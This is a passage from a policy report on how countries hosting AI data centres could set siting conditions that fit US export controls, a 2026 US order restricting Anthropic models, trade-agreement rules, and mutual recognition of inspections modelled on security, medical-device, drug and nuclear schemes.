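The total covers all sites that a company has linked to work as a single system, so a company could not avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two linked buildings. The licence requirement also continues after delivery. If a British data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, whoever makes the change needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will decide applications case by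 case. It has exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

Under the second change, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. BIS has exempted chips going to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, provided that the required reports are filed. TNW describes these reports as monthly. The commerce secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

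The main allied hosts are not among the five, and BIS has formally withdrawn the worldwide licence requirement in the 2025 rule. Ordinary shipments to Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Norway or Portugal are therefore not subject to a destination-based licence requirement. But the control on remote access applies to data centres "wherever located", including those in allied countries.

Some of this may change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be key issues. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier cloud deals are contestable.

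### Where licence duties and host conditions meet

The table compares the conditions in the specimen text with the closest duties in US export law. The last column is a judgement.

| Host condition | Closest US duty | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips every quarter | Suppliers' shipping records, plus monthly reports for some sites | One inventory could serve both |
| Identify large customers | Check customers for owners in embargoed countries | One file could serve both |
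| Secure the site and its network | Security standards for approved users | Parallel, but one audit might cover both |
| Report serious AI incidents | Disclosure of export violations | Mostly separate |
| Send meter readings | No close equivalent | Host only |
| Give notice of training runs and tests | No close equivalent | Host only |
| Answer an inspector's questions | Limits on sharing controlled items or information | Possible clash |

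Combining customer checks would reduce duplicated work the most. The specimen requires cloud providers to name any customer using at least a tenth of a site's chips. On a 100-megawatt site, that is about 8,300 H100-equivalents, or 133 million units of TPP, which is eleven times the US threshold. A Chinese customer renting 1,000 chips would therefore fall under the US rule without appearing in the host's records. A provider could collect names and ownership details from every customer above the US threshold, use them to decide whether it needs a US licence, and send the host only the names of those above the host's threshold, so host governments would not have to lower theirs.

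Host countries could also help the US government prevent chip diversion by comparing operators' chip inventories with shipping records. If Nvidia's records showed 20,000 chips shipped to a site and the operator had declared 19,000, the host would have reason to look for the other thousand. They might be spares in a warehouse, or someone might have smuggled them out. BIS cannot easily detect missing chips from shipping records alone, because those show where chips went but not whether they stayed there.

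The two systems differ more over training runs. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies using American chips to train advanced models, but its threshold measures how much capacity a customer has, not what the customer does with it. An American developer could use 50,000 chips in Norway for a huge training run without triggering the remote-access control, so host governments would need their own notice requirement to learn about it.

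Host inspections could conflict with the terms of a US export licence. Suppose a licence for a site limits who may receive technical information about its servers, and a host's inspector asks for the network design to check whether outgoing data is capped. The operator would have to refuse the inspector or risk breaching its licence. Conversely, a host's secrecy law could prevent an operator from giving BIS a customer's name.

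An extra clause in the common text could deal with most such cases:

11. A company may give US authorities any record that US export law requires. If a US licence or order prevents it from showing something to a host's inspector, it must identify the restriction within five working days and apply for permission. Meanwhile, it must offer a summary checked by an independent auditor.

This would not help if US officials refused permission or ordered the company to keep the restriction secret. The host could then withhold approval for the next expansion, but it could not make the company's compliance lawful in the United States.

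### Three cases

In the cases below, each company is building a 100-megawatt site. Malaysia is outside the coalition, and Britain applies the coalition's conditions.

| | US hyperscaler in Britain | Same company in Malaysia | Korean operator in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed because of the country | No | No, if the required reports are filed | Yes |
| Licence needed to rent a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
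| Coalition conditions apply | Yes | No | No |

**The US hyperscaler in Britain** can import its chips without a licence. It must check its customers under US law and declare its chips to the British authority, and it can use much of the same information for both. If it wanted to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese carmaker, it would need a US licence even if the British government had no objection, and Britain's conditions could add further requirements.

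**In Malaysia**, the same company is not subject to the coalition's conditions and benefits from the exclusion for American firms. But it still has to check for Chinese customers, and someone has to report on the chips. That may be the supplier, because Morrison Foerster describes reporting as a duty of the exporter, reexporter or transferor. The difference in paperwork between Britain and Malaysia is therefore smaller than it was before November. It probably still matters little to the choice of country compared with Malaysia's shorter wait for electricity.

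The Korean operator needs a licence for its Malaysian site, although South Korea is a US ally and the company could import the same chips to Korea without one. Waiting for the licence could cost it as much as an equally long delay caused by the host country's conditions. The requirement is so new that it is uncertain how long BIS will take. The operator might become an approved user, but that status has its own security standards and reviews.

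The November rule therefore gives Korean, Japanese and European operators a reason to build at home or in another allied country. This would reduce leakage from a coalition, but only among companies that own a fairly small share of the world's AI compute. American hyperscalers, which matter most, keep their access to Malaysia.

Chips are harder to classify when their owner and user come from different countries. If Nscale installed chips in Malaysia for Microsoft, a British company would own them and an American company would use them. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering qualifying US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users", which might include Microsoft in this arrangement. Companies would want BIS to confirm this before ordering billions of dollars' worth of chips.

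### The June 2026 order

The US government has also applied export law to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for something the general rules may not cover. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

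Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 the same day for all customers, not just foreign ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the models for "all users in all regions", The Express Tribune reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

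Anthropic thought there had been a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. By the end of June the department had authorised release to certain trusted partners, and it later lifted the controls.

The legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented application of export controls to the mere use of a model. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export if they could not download it or receive its code. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order at the time, so outsiders relied largely on Anthropic's account. The models went offline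 despite the legal uncertainty.

The order shows that hosting data centres does not guarantee a country access to the models they run. A site in London could keep its chips, electricity and staff and still lose within hours the models its customers wanted. Siting conditions would not prevent this, because they give the host no right to the model. An order of this kind could also interfere with safety testing, because a British official would be a foreign person and the developer would need a US licence to give that official access to a model. The specimen conditions reduce this problem by requiring test results instead of access to the model.

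However, the order is weak evidence that Washington would punish hosts for setting conditions. It was not a response to anything a host government had done, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, places it within a growing dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. The order also deprived American customers of the models and hurt an American company, which would discourage repeated use.

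### The risk of retaliation through licences

Washington could also put pressure on a host by hurting its preferred partners, without doing much harm to American hyperscalers. If the commerce secretary added Norway to the five countries that need licences, Nscale's shipments to Narvik could face delays, while an American company that bought its own chips would remain exempt. A small host acting alone would find this threat hard to ignore.

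The stated reason for adding a country is the risk of diversion, and a rule requiring companies to report their chips should reduce that risk. Using the power against Norway because it asked for such reports would contradict the purpose of the November rule. But national security decisions are hard to challenge in US courts, and the June order suggests officials will stretch the law when they think it necessary. Targeting every member at once would cost the United States more, because it would slow American chip sales in several of the largest allied markets.

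Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" also face possible consequences, which BIS says include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system. BIS could also blacklist foreign companies or temporarily ban exports to them. A host that stopped companies from answering BIS's questions might be accused of tolerating evasion, although asking Microsoft for a quarterly chip count is not evasion. That risk is a good reason to include the extra clause from the start.

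Host governments can also test Washington's attitude before they adopt the conditions. In a joint comment on the November rule, they could offer to reconcile chip inventories with suppliers' shipping records, and ask BIS to accept the same customer file that operators prepare for the hosts. They could also ask BIS to promise to consult countries that keep such records before adding them to the licence list. If BIS declined to answer, the hosts would learn that even their most useful records carry some risk of a dispute.

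## Checking the conditions against trade agreements

Trade agreements restrict how a country may regulate foreign services and software, so a company that disliked the conditions could ask its government to challenge them as a barrier to trade. To check a draft condition, a lawyer would ask whether the agreement covers the service, whether the condition treats foreign firms worse than others, and whether it forces them to compute locally or disclose source code. A condition that conflicts with the agreement can still be lawful if an exception applies.

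### The agreements that apply to each host

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies to all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the hosts, the United States and China. Newer agreements, such as the Pacific trade pact CPTPP, add rules on digital trade. CPTPP's members include Japan, Canada, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has stricter versions of several of the same clauses.

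| Host | GATS | CPTPP | Main other partners in agreements with rules on local computing or source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Japan, EU, Norway and Iceland |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | United States and Mexico |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | United States, Britain, EU |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Singapore, EU (signed 2026) |
| EU | Yes | No | Singapore, Japan, Britain, South Korea (signed 2026) |
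| Norway | Yes | No | Britain |

Some of these agreements are very new. The EU's agreement with Singapore took effect on 1 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). Reuters' *EU and South Korea deepen ties with digital pact to bolster trade* (2026) reports that the EU and South Korea signed theirs on 10 June. The agreement then still needed the European Parliament's consent, according to *EU and the Republic of Korea sign landmark Digital Trade Agreement* from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Canada had not ratified Britain's accession to the CPTPP when Britain joined in December 2024, and the pact applies between the two countries only once Canada does so.

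The United States can bring a case against any host under the GATS and against Canada under the USMCA. Its 2019 digital trade agreement with Japan has similar clauses but no procedure for settling disputes. The United States is not in the CPTPP. An American company's subsidiary in Singapore might count as a Singaporean firm under that agreement, but only a member government can bring a case under the digital rules. Singapore would have little reason to bring a case against Britain on Microsoft's behalf.

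### Coverage

The GATS covers services that a company sells across a border and services that it sells through a local subsidiary. Microsoft would be doing the first if it served a customer in Lisbon from a data centre in Texas, and probably the second if it used one in Sines, Portugal. Every WTO member must treat services from all other members alike. Members must treat foreign firms no less favourably than domestic ones only in sectors they have listed, but the main hosts have listed computer services with few reservations.

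A company that trains its own model in its own data centre sells no service there, at least until customers start using the model. To challenge a training notice, it might therefore have to rely on investment rules, which differ from treaty to treaty, rather than rules on trade in services. This may make the training notice harder to challenge than a duty on cloud sales.

The digital chapters of the CPTPP and the USMCA have another gap that helps the hosts. *Electronic Commerce* and the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) both exclude "information held or processed by or on behalf of a Party", along with measures on how a government collects it. Chip declarations and incident notices would become information that a government holds, so a host could argue that these chapters do not apply to its reporting duties. A tribunal might reject such a broad reading, because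 a government that demanded source code would also be collecting information, and the ban on such demands would then mean very little.

### Equal treatment

A condition can discriminate through its effects even if its wording is neutral. The specimen conditions use the same wording for Nscale and Microsoft, which helps. But a WTO panel hearing a complaint under the GATS would examine how the conditions affected competition between foreign and domestic firms, and the complaining government would not have to prove that the hosts meant to favour their own firms.

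The threshold for training notices is the condition most open to challenge. The hosts like South Korea's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP partly because Mistral's and Cohere's models fall below it. If an official said so, American lawyers could argue that the hosts had set the threshold to spare their own developers. The hosts would do better to publish a technical case for the figure, based on what models trained with that much compute can do, and to apply it to Mistral as soon as one of its models crosses it. They could also point out that the size threshold for sites, about 30 megawatts, would cover large European operators as well as American ones.

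The CPTPP and the USMCA also forbid discrimination against foreign "digital products", which include computer programs. A downloaded model probably counts as one, but a model used through the cloud looks more like a service. Neither clause applies to subsidies, so a host has more freedom to attach conditions to a grant.

### Conditions on a site and rules that keep data at home

Both agreements bar a member from requiring a company "to use or locate computing facilities in that Party's territory" as a condition of doing business there. Such requirements are known as data localisation. An example would be a German rule that every company selling hospital software must keep patients' records on German servers. A siting condition differs because it applies only to a company that has already chosen to build in the country. Norway can require whoever builds at Narvik to log visitors, and a company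 that dislikes the rule can still serve Norwegian customers from a data centre in Texas.

The agreements differ in when they let a country require local computing. The CPTPP allows it for "a legitimate public policy objective" if the rule is not a disguised trade barrier and restricts companies no more than the objective requires. The EU–Singapore agreement has a similar exception, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement including prohibition of data localisation requirements*, and its ban also covers rules favouring domestic infrastructure. The USMCA article has no exception of its own, so Canada would have to rely on one of the agreement's general exceptions to require local computing.

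Most hosts want sites to reserve capacity. This is not localisation if a site only has to offer some of its chips to local users, but it would be if the host also required those users' suppliers to run their services there.

The specimen's security rule capping the data that leaves a site may conflict with both agreements, which protect cross-border transfers of data. At a cap of one megabyte a second, a 2-terabyte file of model weights would take 23 days to leave Norway, a serious restriction for a developer that wanted to run its new model in Texas. Security is a legitimate objective that can justify an exception, but a complainant could argue that a milder rule would be enough. Under the USMCA, the exception also doesn't cover a rule that puts foreign suppliers at a disadvantage by treating transfers differently just because they cross a border. The technical annex should therefore apply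 the cap to all outgoing data, wherever it goes, and let a developer move its own weights through an approved secure channel.

### Source code and model weights

The CPTPP forbids governments from demanding "transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software on their territory. The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software "used for critical infrastructure", so it is narrower than the description in Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for electronic commerce?*, which says simply that it prevents governments from demanding a company's source code. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, so the clause probably does not protect the programs that control a British site's power and cooling. It might protect a customer's AI model that only runs there.

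The USMCA clause is broader because it has no mass-market limit and also protects an algorithm "expressed in that source code". But it is also more flexible, because regulators can obtain the code or the algorithm for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they guard against leaks. If a model at a Canadian site attacked another company's network, Canada could demand the relevant code under this exception. A standing order for every developer to deposit its code before training would be much harder to describe as specific. The exception also mentions only the regulator that makes the request, so Canadian officials could be in breach if they passed the code on to Norway.

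Britain's agreement with Japan likewise protects algorithms as well as code, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan notes, and makes similar allowance for regulators. *Written evidence from Dr Emily Jones & Beatriz Kira* drew British MPs' attention to how such clauses could affect the regulation of new technologies and citizens' right to an explanation. The EU–Singapore agreement has separate articles on source code and the right to regulate, as listed in *Agreement on digital trade*.

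Neither the CPTPP nor the USMCA mentions model weights. A demand for weights is probably outside the CPTPP clause, which covers source code, because weights are numbers produced by training rather than code written by programmers. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", so a developer could argue that the weights and code together form one. A host government could reply that weights sit in a separate file and are not "expressed in" the code. No tribunal has decided which reading is correct.

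The hosts have little reason to test whether trade agreements let them demand a model's weights. Each copy kept in a government office would be one more that thieves could steal, and the specimen conditions require test results and a training notice instead.

### The general exceptions

If a condition did breach the GATS, the host could invoke the agreement's general exceptions, several of which the CPTPP and the USMCA also adopt. *General exceptions under the GATS* (Delimatsis and Gargne, 2020) describes the exceptions as a way to balance trade commitments against aims such as public health, public order, safety and morals. AI safety is not listed by name, so a host would have to argue that its condition was necessary to protect life or public order, or to enforce a lawful safety rule.

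It is hard to show that a measure is "necessary" under WTO law, because the complainant can propose a less restrictive one that would work as well. For incident reports, the obvious alternative would be a voluntary code. Canada could answer that the major frontier developers never signed its voluntary code.

Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the condition must also avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail". The United States lost on a similar requirement in 2005, in a case Antigua brought against its restrictions on internet gambling. The WTO's judges accepted that the restrictions protected public morals, but ruled against the United States because its law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A host that enforced its security rules at Microsoft's site but overlooked the same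 faults at a national champion's would lose for much the same reason.

### How far a state can judge its own security

Governments usually prefer the security exception because it lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Weber and Baisch, in *Revisiting the Public Moral/Order and the Security Exceptions Under the GATS*, observed a growing tendency to justify trade barriers with such exceptions. The GATS version is limited, chiefly to war or other emergencies in international relations, supplies for armed forces, and nuclear materials. WTO panels have interpreted nearly identical wording in the agreements on goods and intellectual property.

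In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint that Russia was blocking its road and rail traffic to Central Asia. Russia argued that it alone could judge its security needs and that the panel had no power to review them. The panel disagreed, holding that whether an emergency existed was a fact it could check for itself. Russia could decide what its essential interests were, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to have some plausible connection to those interests. Russia still won, because the crisis with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

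A year later, a panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop a Qatari broadcaster from dealing with Saudi lawyers, but found no plausible link between national security and its failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes. In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs, finding that worldwide overcapacity in steel was not an emergency in international relations. Norway, a likely member of the coalition, was among the countries that brought those cases.

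A host that relied on a general fear of future AI would probably lose under these rulings. It would have a better case if a hostile state had just stolen model weights during a serious crisis, but only for conditions related to theft. The CPTPP and the USMCA give hosts more freedom because their security exceptions refer to what a state "considers necessary" without listing the circumstances, though tribunals have not yet settled how much more. The United States has always maintained that each state judges its own security needs, so American lawyers would find it awkward to argue the opposite against Canada.

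A win at the WTO might also achieve little. Its appeal court has had too few judges to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing. Some members, including the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan, have agreed to use a substitute, but the United States has not. The United States also has quicker ways to put pressure on a host than a WTO case.

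### Digital promises in the US trade deals

The deals President Trump made in 2025 added political promises to these treaties. In August 2025 the EU agreed with the United States to address unjustified barriers to digital trade and said it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make the largest internet companies pay telecoms operators. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt technology security rules in line with American ones. The coalition's security condition would fit well with the promise on security rules. South Korea promised in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

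Britain agreed in May 2025 to negotiate on digital trade but kept its tax on the revenue of large online companies. Japan's deal mostly covered tariffs and investment, so the 2019 agreement remains its main digital commitment to Washington. None of these promises rules out siting conditions. But "unjustified" and "unnecessary" are vague, and the US government can raise tariffs if it disagrees with a host about what they mean.

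### Tariffs over digital rules

A host could pass every legal test above and still face a US tariff. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits tariffs against foreign practices that are "unreasonable" and burden American commerce, and a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any treaty. Within weeks of the Supreme Court striking down a key part of Trump's tariffs early in 2026, the US Trade Representative (USTR) had opened Section 301 investigations into the EU, Japan, South Korea and others (B2B News, *US probes trade practices of EU, China, India*, 2026).

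In November USTR (2026) found the manufacturing practices of 14 economies unreasonable. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that the proposed tariff is open for comment until 5 January 2027. These findings concern manufacturing, not digital rules, but a government waiting for a tariff decision will be reluctant to give Washington new grounds for complaint.

Other threats have specifically concerned digital rules. In July 2026, 25 US lawmakers urged Trump to act against the EU's rules, according to *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026). Three days later, Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices, a day after the EU had fined Google €890 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Washington think tank ITIF had already argued for investigating the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among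 large online platforms, in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

In December 2025 the US government also threatened individual companies, naming nine European firms that might face fees or restrictions in response to EU digital taxes and rules. TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax* mentions SAP, Siemens and Spotify, and Mistral was also on the list. With Brazil, the US has gone beyond threats. USTR investigated Brazilian practices in digital trade and payments, ethanol, deforestation and other areas, and published findings against some of them in its *Notice of Determination in Brazil 301 Investigation* (2026).

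South Korea has tried to settle the matter in advance. In July its trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, met ten members of Congress and representatives of Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and Qualcomm in Washington (박, 2026, *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'*). He told the companies that Korea's digital laws were not aimed at any particular country or firm. A host coalition should hold similar talks before it publishes its text.

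Most of these disputes began with rules that cost American companies money, such as taxes, fines and fees. A quarterly chip declaration costs them very little. The first large fine on a hyperscaler would probably cause more trouble than the conditions, so the hosts might at first enforce the conditions by withholding approval for a company's next expansion.

### Ranking the conditions by risk

The table applies the tests to a reporting duty, an inspection duty and several forms of preference for coalition members. The ratings are judgements. The last column covers any kind of American retaliation.

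| Condition | Main legal problem | Legal risk | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report chips, incidents and training runs | Thresholds that spare local firms | Low | Low |
| Let inspectors check the site and its logs | Unequal enforcement, leaks of secrets | Low to medium | Medium |
| Let inspectors demand code or weights | Source-code clauses | Medium to high | High |
| Favour any site that meets the conditions | Unequal access to certification | Medium | Medium |
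| Favour only sites in member countries | Unequal treatment of other countries | High | High |
| Charge a levy on services from other sites | Unequal treatment, bans on digital duties | Very high | Very high |

**A reporting duty** is the safest condition because it doesn't restrict what companies sell or where they sell it from. It should apply to every operator at the same thresholds, and the host should protect the information it receives.

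**An inspection duty** is nearly as safe if inspectors look at meters, doors and access logs. It is riskier if they read the software that controls the network, which may be protected source code. An inspection of a named site on a set date has a good chance of counting as specific under the USMCA exception. Inspectors should read the code on site without taking a copy.

**A preference for coalition members** conflicts with the GATS rule that a country must treat all WTO members alike. Countries can depart from that rule in a broad trade agreement, but an agreement on data centres alone would be too narrow to qualify. They can also recognise one another's standards and certificates, as long as other countries get a fair chance to negotiate the same arrangement. The shared fast-track approval could use this route if the coalition stayed open to new members.

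If anyone can obtain the advantage, a country has less reason to join. The hosts could reduce this problem by attaching the preference to sites instead of countries. A data centre in Texas would then qualify if its operator made the same declarations and paid for an approved inspection. A site in Portugal would get that inspection from its own government, so membership would still save companies some time and money, though perhaps not enough to keep a wavering host in the coalition.

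Trade rules limit the conditions that governments can attach to public contracts. The GATS rules on equal treatment and the digital chapters exclude government purchasing, but a WTO agreement on procurement covers the main hosts and the United States and forbids discrimination in the contracts that each has listed. A British ministry buying cloud services under such a contract could specify how secure the site must be, but it could not simply require a site in Norway or Canada.

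The levy on AI services from non-compliant sites would be the hardest to defend. The CPTPP bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, and the USMCA bans customs duties, fees and other charges on imported digital products. Both allow internal taxes that comply with the rest of the agreement, but it would be hard to show that a tax falling mainly on services from outside the coalition does so. The levy would also resemble the digital services taxes over which Trump threatened some EU countries with a 100% tariff, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

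## Accepting one another's inspections

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's inspection or certificate as its own. Trade rules allow this if other countries get a fair chance to join. No governments have agreed to do this for AI data centres, but they have decades of experience doing so for security products, medicines and nuclear sites.

### Why a company would want it and a host might refuse

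Suppose a company has one data centre in each of six member countries. Every building needs its own visit, whatever the governments agree. But the company probably uses the same systems at all six sites to count chips, check customers and control administrators' access. Without recognition, six regulators would each examine those systems. If they account for half the work of an inspection, recognition would cut the total from 6 units to

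0.5 + (6 × 0.5) = 3.5,

a saving of 42%. The saving would be larger if hosts also wanted to check sites abroad. Norway might care whether the chip declarations at Sines are honest, because one training run can use both countries. If all six governments insisted on seeing all six sites, the company would receive 36 visits instead of six.

A host's main reason to refuse a partner's inspection reports is that the inspecting government may want the site to do well. Portugal, for example, has an interest in the Sines site growing. If its inspectors missed a fault there and thieves took a British company's model weights, British ministers would have to explain why they had relied on a Portuguese report. Hosts may also doubt that a partner can keep their companies' secrets.

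### What a government can recognise

A cautious government might recognise only test results. Canada could accept Norway's measurement of how fast data can leave a site, but decide for itself whether that was slow enough. It could go further and recognise inspectors, accepting reports from any person or firm that has passed a common assessment. Or it could recognise Norway's whole regulatory system. This would save the most work but require the most trust, because Canada would rely on Norwegian law, staff and supervision for inspections it had no part in planning.

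### Security certificates

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, a laboratory tests a product such as a firewall, a national body certifies the result, and the other members accept the certificate. A manufacturer can therefore pay for one evaluation instead of several. The total saving is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many countries would otherwise have required their own evaluations. Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

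The arrangement's members generally have to accept one another's certificates only up to the second of seven levels of scrutiny. They accept some up to the fourth level if the product meets a specification that an international technical group wrote for its type. Governments can therefore rely on one another's checks of ordinary products and still examine the most sensitive ones themselves. A certificate covers only the product, not the building that houses it or the staff who run it.

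Countries with little testing capacity can accept certificates without issuing any. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019, when its cyber security centre judged that demand was low and that evaluating individual products mattered less than it used to. New Zealand stopped in 2021. Both still accept other members' certificates. A small host with few large sites could have a similar status in a coalition.

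The EU has since created its own certification scheme based on the same criteria. A document from CSEC, Sweden's certification body, explains how the two coexist. A host coalition would need a similar arrangement if the EU later wrote its own rules for inspecting data centres.

### Medical devices

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets an approved firm audit a manufacturer once for regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. In its 2014–2016 pilot, the firms' reports mostly met the program's requirements but were not always useful to regulators. MDSAP (2017) found that 88% of 108 sampled reports met the requirements. Four of the regulators then read 61 reports to see whether they could base decisions on them. Only 36 (59%) were usable by all four, against a target of 80%.

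Three of the four regulators individually found enough reports usable, so one country's needs probably caused much of the shortfall. The program responded by expanding the audit instructions and making the report template more specific. It had also planned to measure how consistently regulators judged the same report, but dropped this because they were applying different legal requirements. A host coalition could avoid much of this trouble by using identical conditions.

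Only 161 manufacturing sites had asked to take part by the end of the pilot, equal to less than 5% of the roughly 3,300 manufacturers in Canada's licensing system. Canada had already announced in December 2015, during the pilot, that it would make the program compulsory. Health Canada's *Notice* (2017) repeats the target of accepting only the program's certificates from January 2019. Health Canada slides on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show that the companies unhappy about the requirement were mostly small ones with low Canadian sales. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* says the agency can use the program's audits in place of its own routine inspections. None of the pilot's criteria measured how much time or money anyone saved.

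To screen out weak auditors, the program's regulators watch a firm carry out three audits before they recognise it, although the original plan required only one. Three of 13 firms had passed by the end of 2016. FDA's *Auditing Organization Availability to Conduct MDSAP Audits* now lists 13 recognised firms and two still waiting. Recognition lasts four years and depends on continued compliance, according to MDSAP's *Letter of Recognition* (2024).

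### Drug factories

In 1998, the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's drug-factory inspections. They never fully carried out the original agreement, and it took 21 years to include every EU country. *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FDA had no comprehensive plan for assessing European inspectorates.

The United States and the EU made progress on accepting each other's drug factory inspections once FDA staff observed the inspectorates at work. According to Abdoo's *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex to the U.S./EU Mutual Recognition* (2019), the FDA began sending experts in 2014 to observe the EU's own audits of its 28 national inspectorates. Those audits used 78 indicators and included visits to factories. The FDA then reviewed each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training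 records and sample reports. It did not require European procedures to be identical to its own, according to its *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023).

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), recognition took effect in November 2017 for seven of today's EU members and in July 2019 for the last, Slovakia. The FDA did not finish a separate round of assessments for veterinary medicines until May 2026.

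Accepting foreign inspections spares regulators a useful but modest amount of work. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that European reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in 2023, when the FDA carried out 1,065 of its own. An industry note, *MRA*, quotes the FDA as saying it avoided 25% of its routine EU inspections in 2019.

The FDA accepted some weaker inspectorates for only part of their work. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* shows that the agency recognised Malta's human-medicines inspectorate except for sterile drugs and biological products, and Slovakia's only for inspections of certain chemical ingredients. A host coalition could likewise accept a new inspectorate's checks of meters and chip counts before accepting its checks of network security.

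Both sides can still inspect any factory. The FDA may do so if an informant contacts it, if it expects a court case or if the European report had a different scope. FDA officials also decide for themselves what penalty is warranted. Sharing inspections would similarly leave Britain and Norway free to respond differently to the same fault at a data centre.

### Nuclear sites

Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material in the EU to weapons. Under an agreement in force since 1977, the IAEA uses Euratom's findings but must be able to verify them. For years, both therefore sent inspectors to many of the same plants.

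In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to share equipment, laboratories and training, and to send one inspector instead of two where one was enough. The IAEA could then spend fewer inspection days in the EU while still reaching its own conclusions.

Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, so a weak national inspectorate matters less. A country that leaves Euratom loses that protection, and when Britain left, its own nuclear regulator had to take over the work. A host coalition would have no inspectorate above its members, but it could get some of the same benefit by putting an inspector from another member on each team.

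### How far common methods for AI have come

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have built some shared methods for testing AI models. From late 2024 to mid-2025 they ran three joint exercises, in which institutes in different countries tried common tests on the same models, including tests in several languages and of AI agents. The network's guidance now advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria when comparing models. It allows them to vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. It also recommends checking automatic grades against human judgement. According to AISI, Singapore's institute has since written about how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone.

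Host inspectors could follow the same principle, with identical pass criteria but some freedom in how they gather evidence. However, inspections are harder to repeat than model tests. A tester in Tokyo can repeat a London test on an identical copy of the model, but an inspector returning to a data centre in Narvik may find that the guards, cables and customers have changed since the last visit. Showing that a building is secure also doesn't show that the models running there are safe. The joint exercises show that governments can agree on methods, but they are weak evidence that Canada would accept a Portuguese report on a data centre's locks and meters.

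### A procedure for data centres

The steps below combine the most useful parts of these schemes. Nobody has adopted them for AI data centres.

| Step | Who acts | How failure would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Common checklist | The coalition's technical staff draft it and members vote | Two teams grade the same evidence differently |
| Training and accreditation | A panel of national regulators | Inspectors miss faults that the panel has planted |
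| Joint pilot visits | Inspectors from at least two members | Their separate reports disagree on serious points |
| Audit of each national body | Auditors from two other members | Missing legal powers, too few staff, thin reports or leaks |
| Recognition | Members vote on each body and each subject | Members keep repeating one another's visits |
| Suspension | A large majority of the other members | Known faults continue, or rivals use suspension to win projects |

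The checklist should state the evidence needed for each condition and the result that counts as a pass. Members could check extra national requirements on the same visit but should report them separately. The coalition should also set the minimum contents of a report, since the FDA once received a three-page foreign inspection report with too little detail to use.

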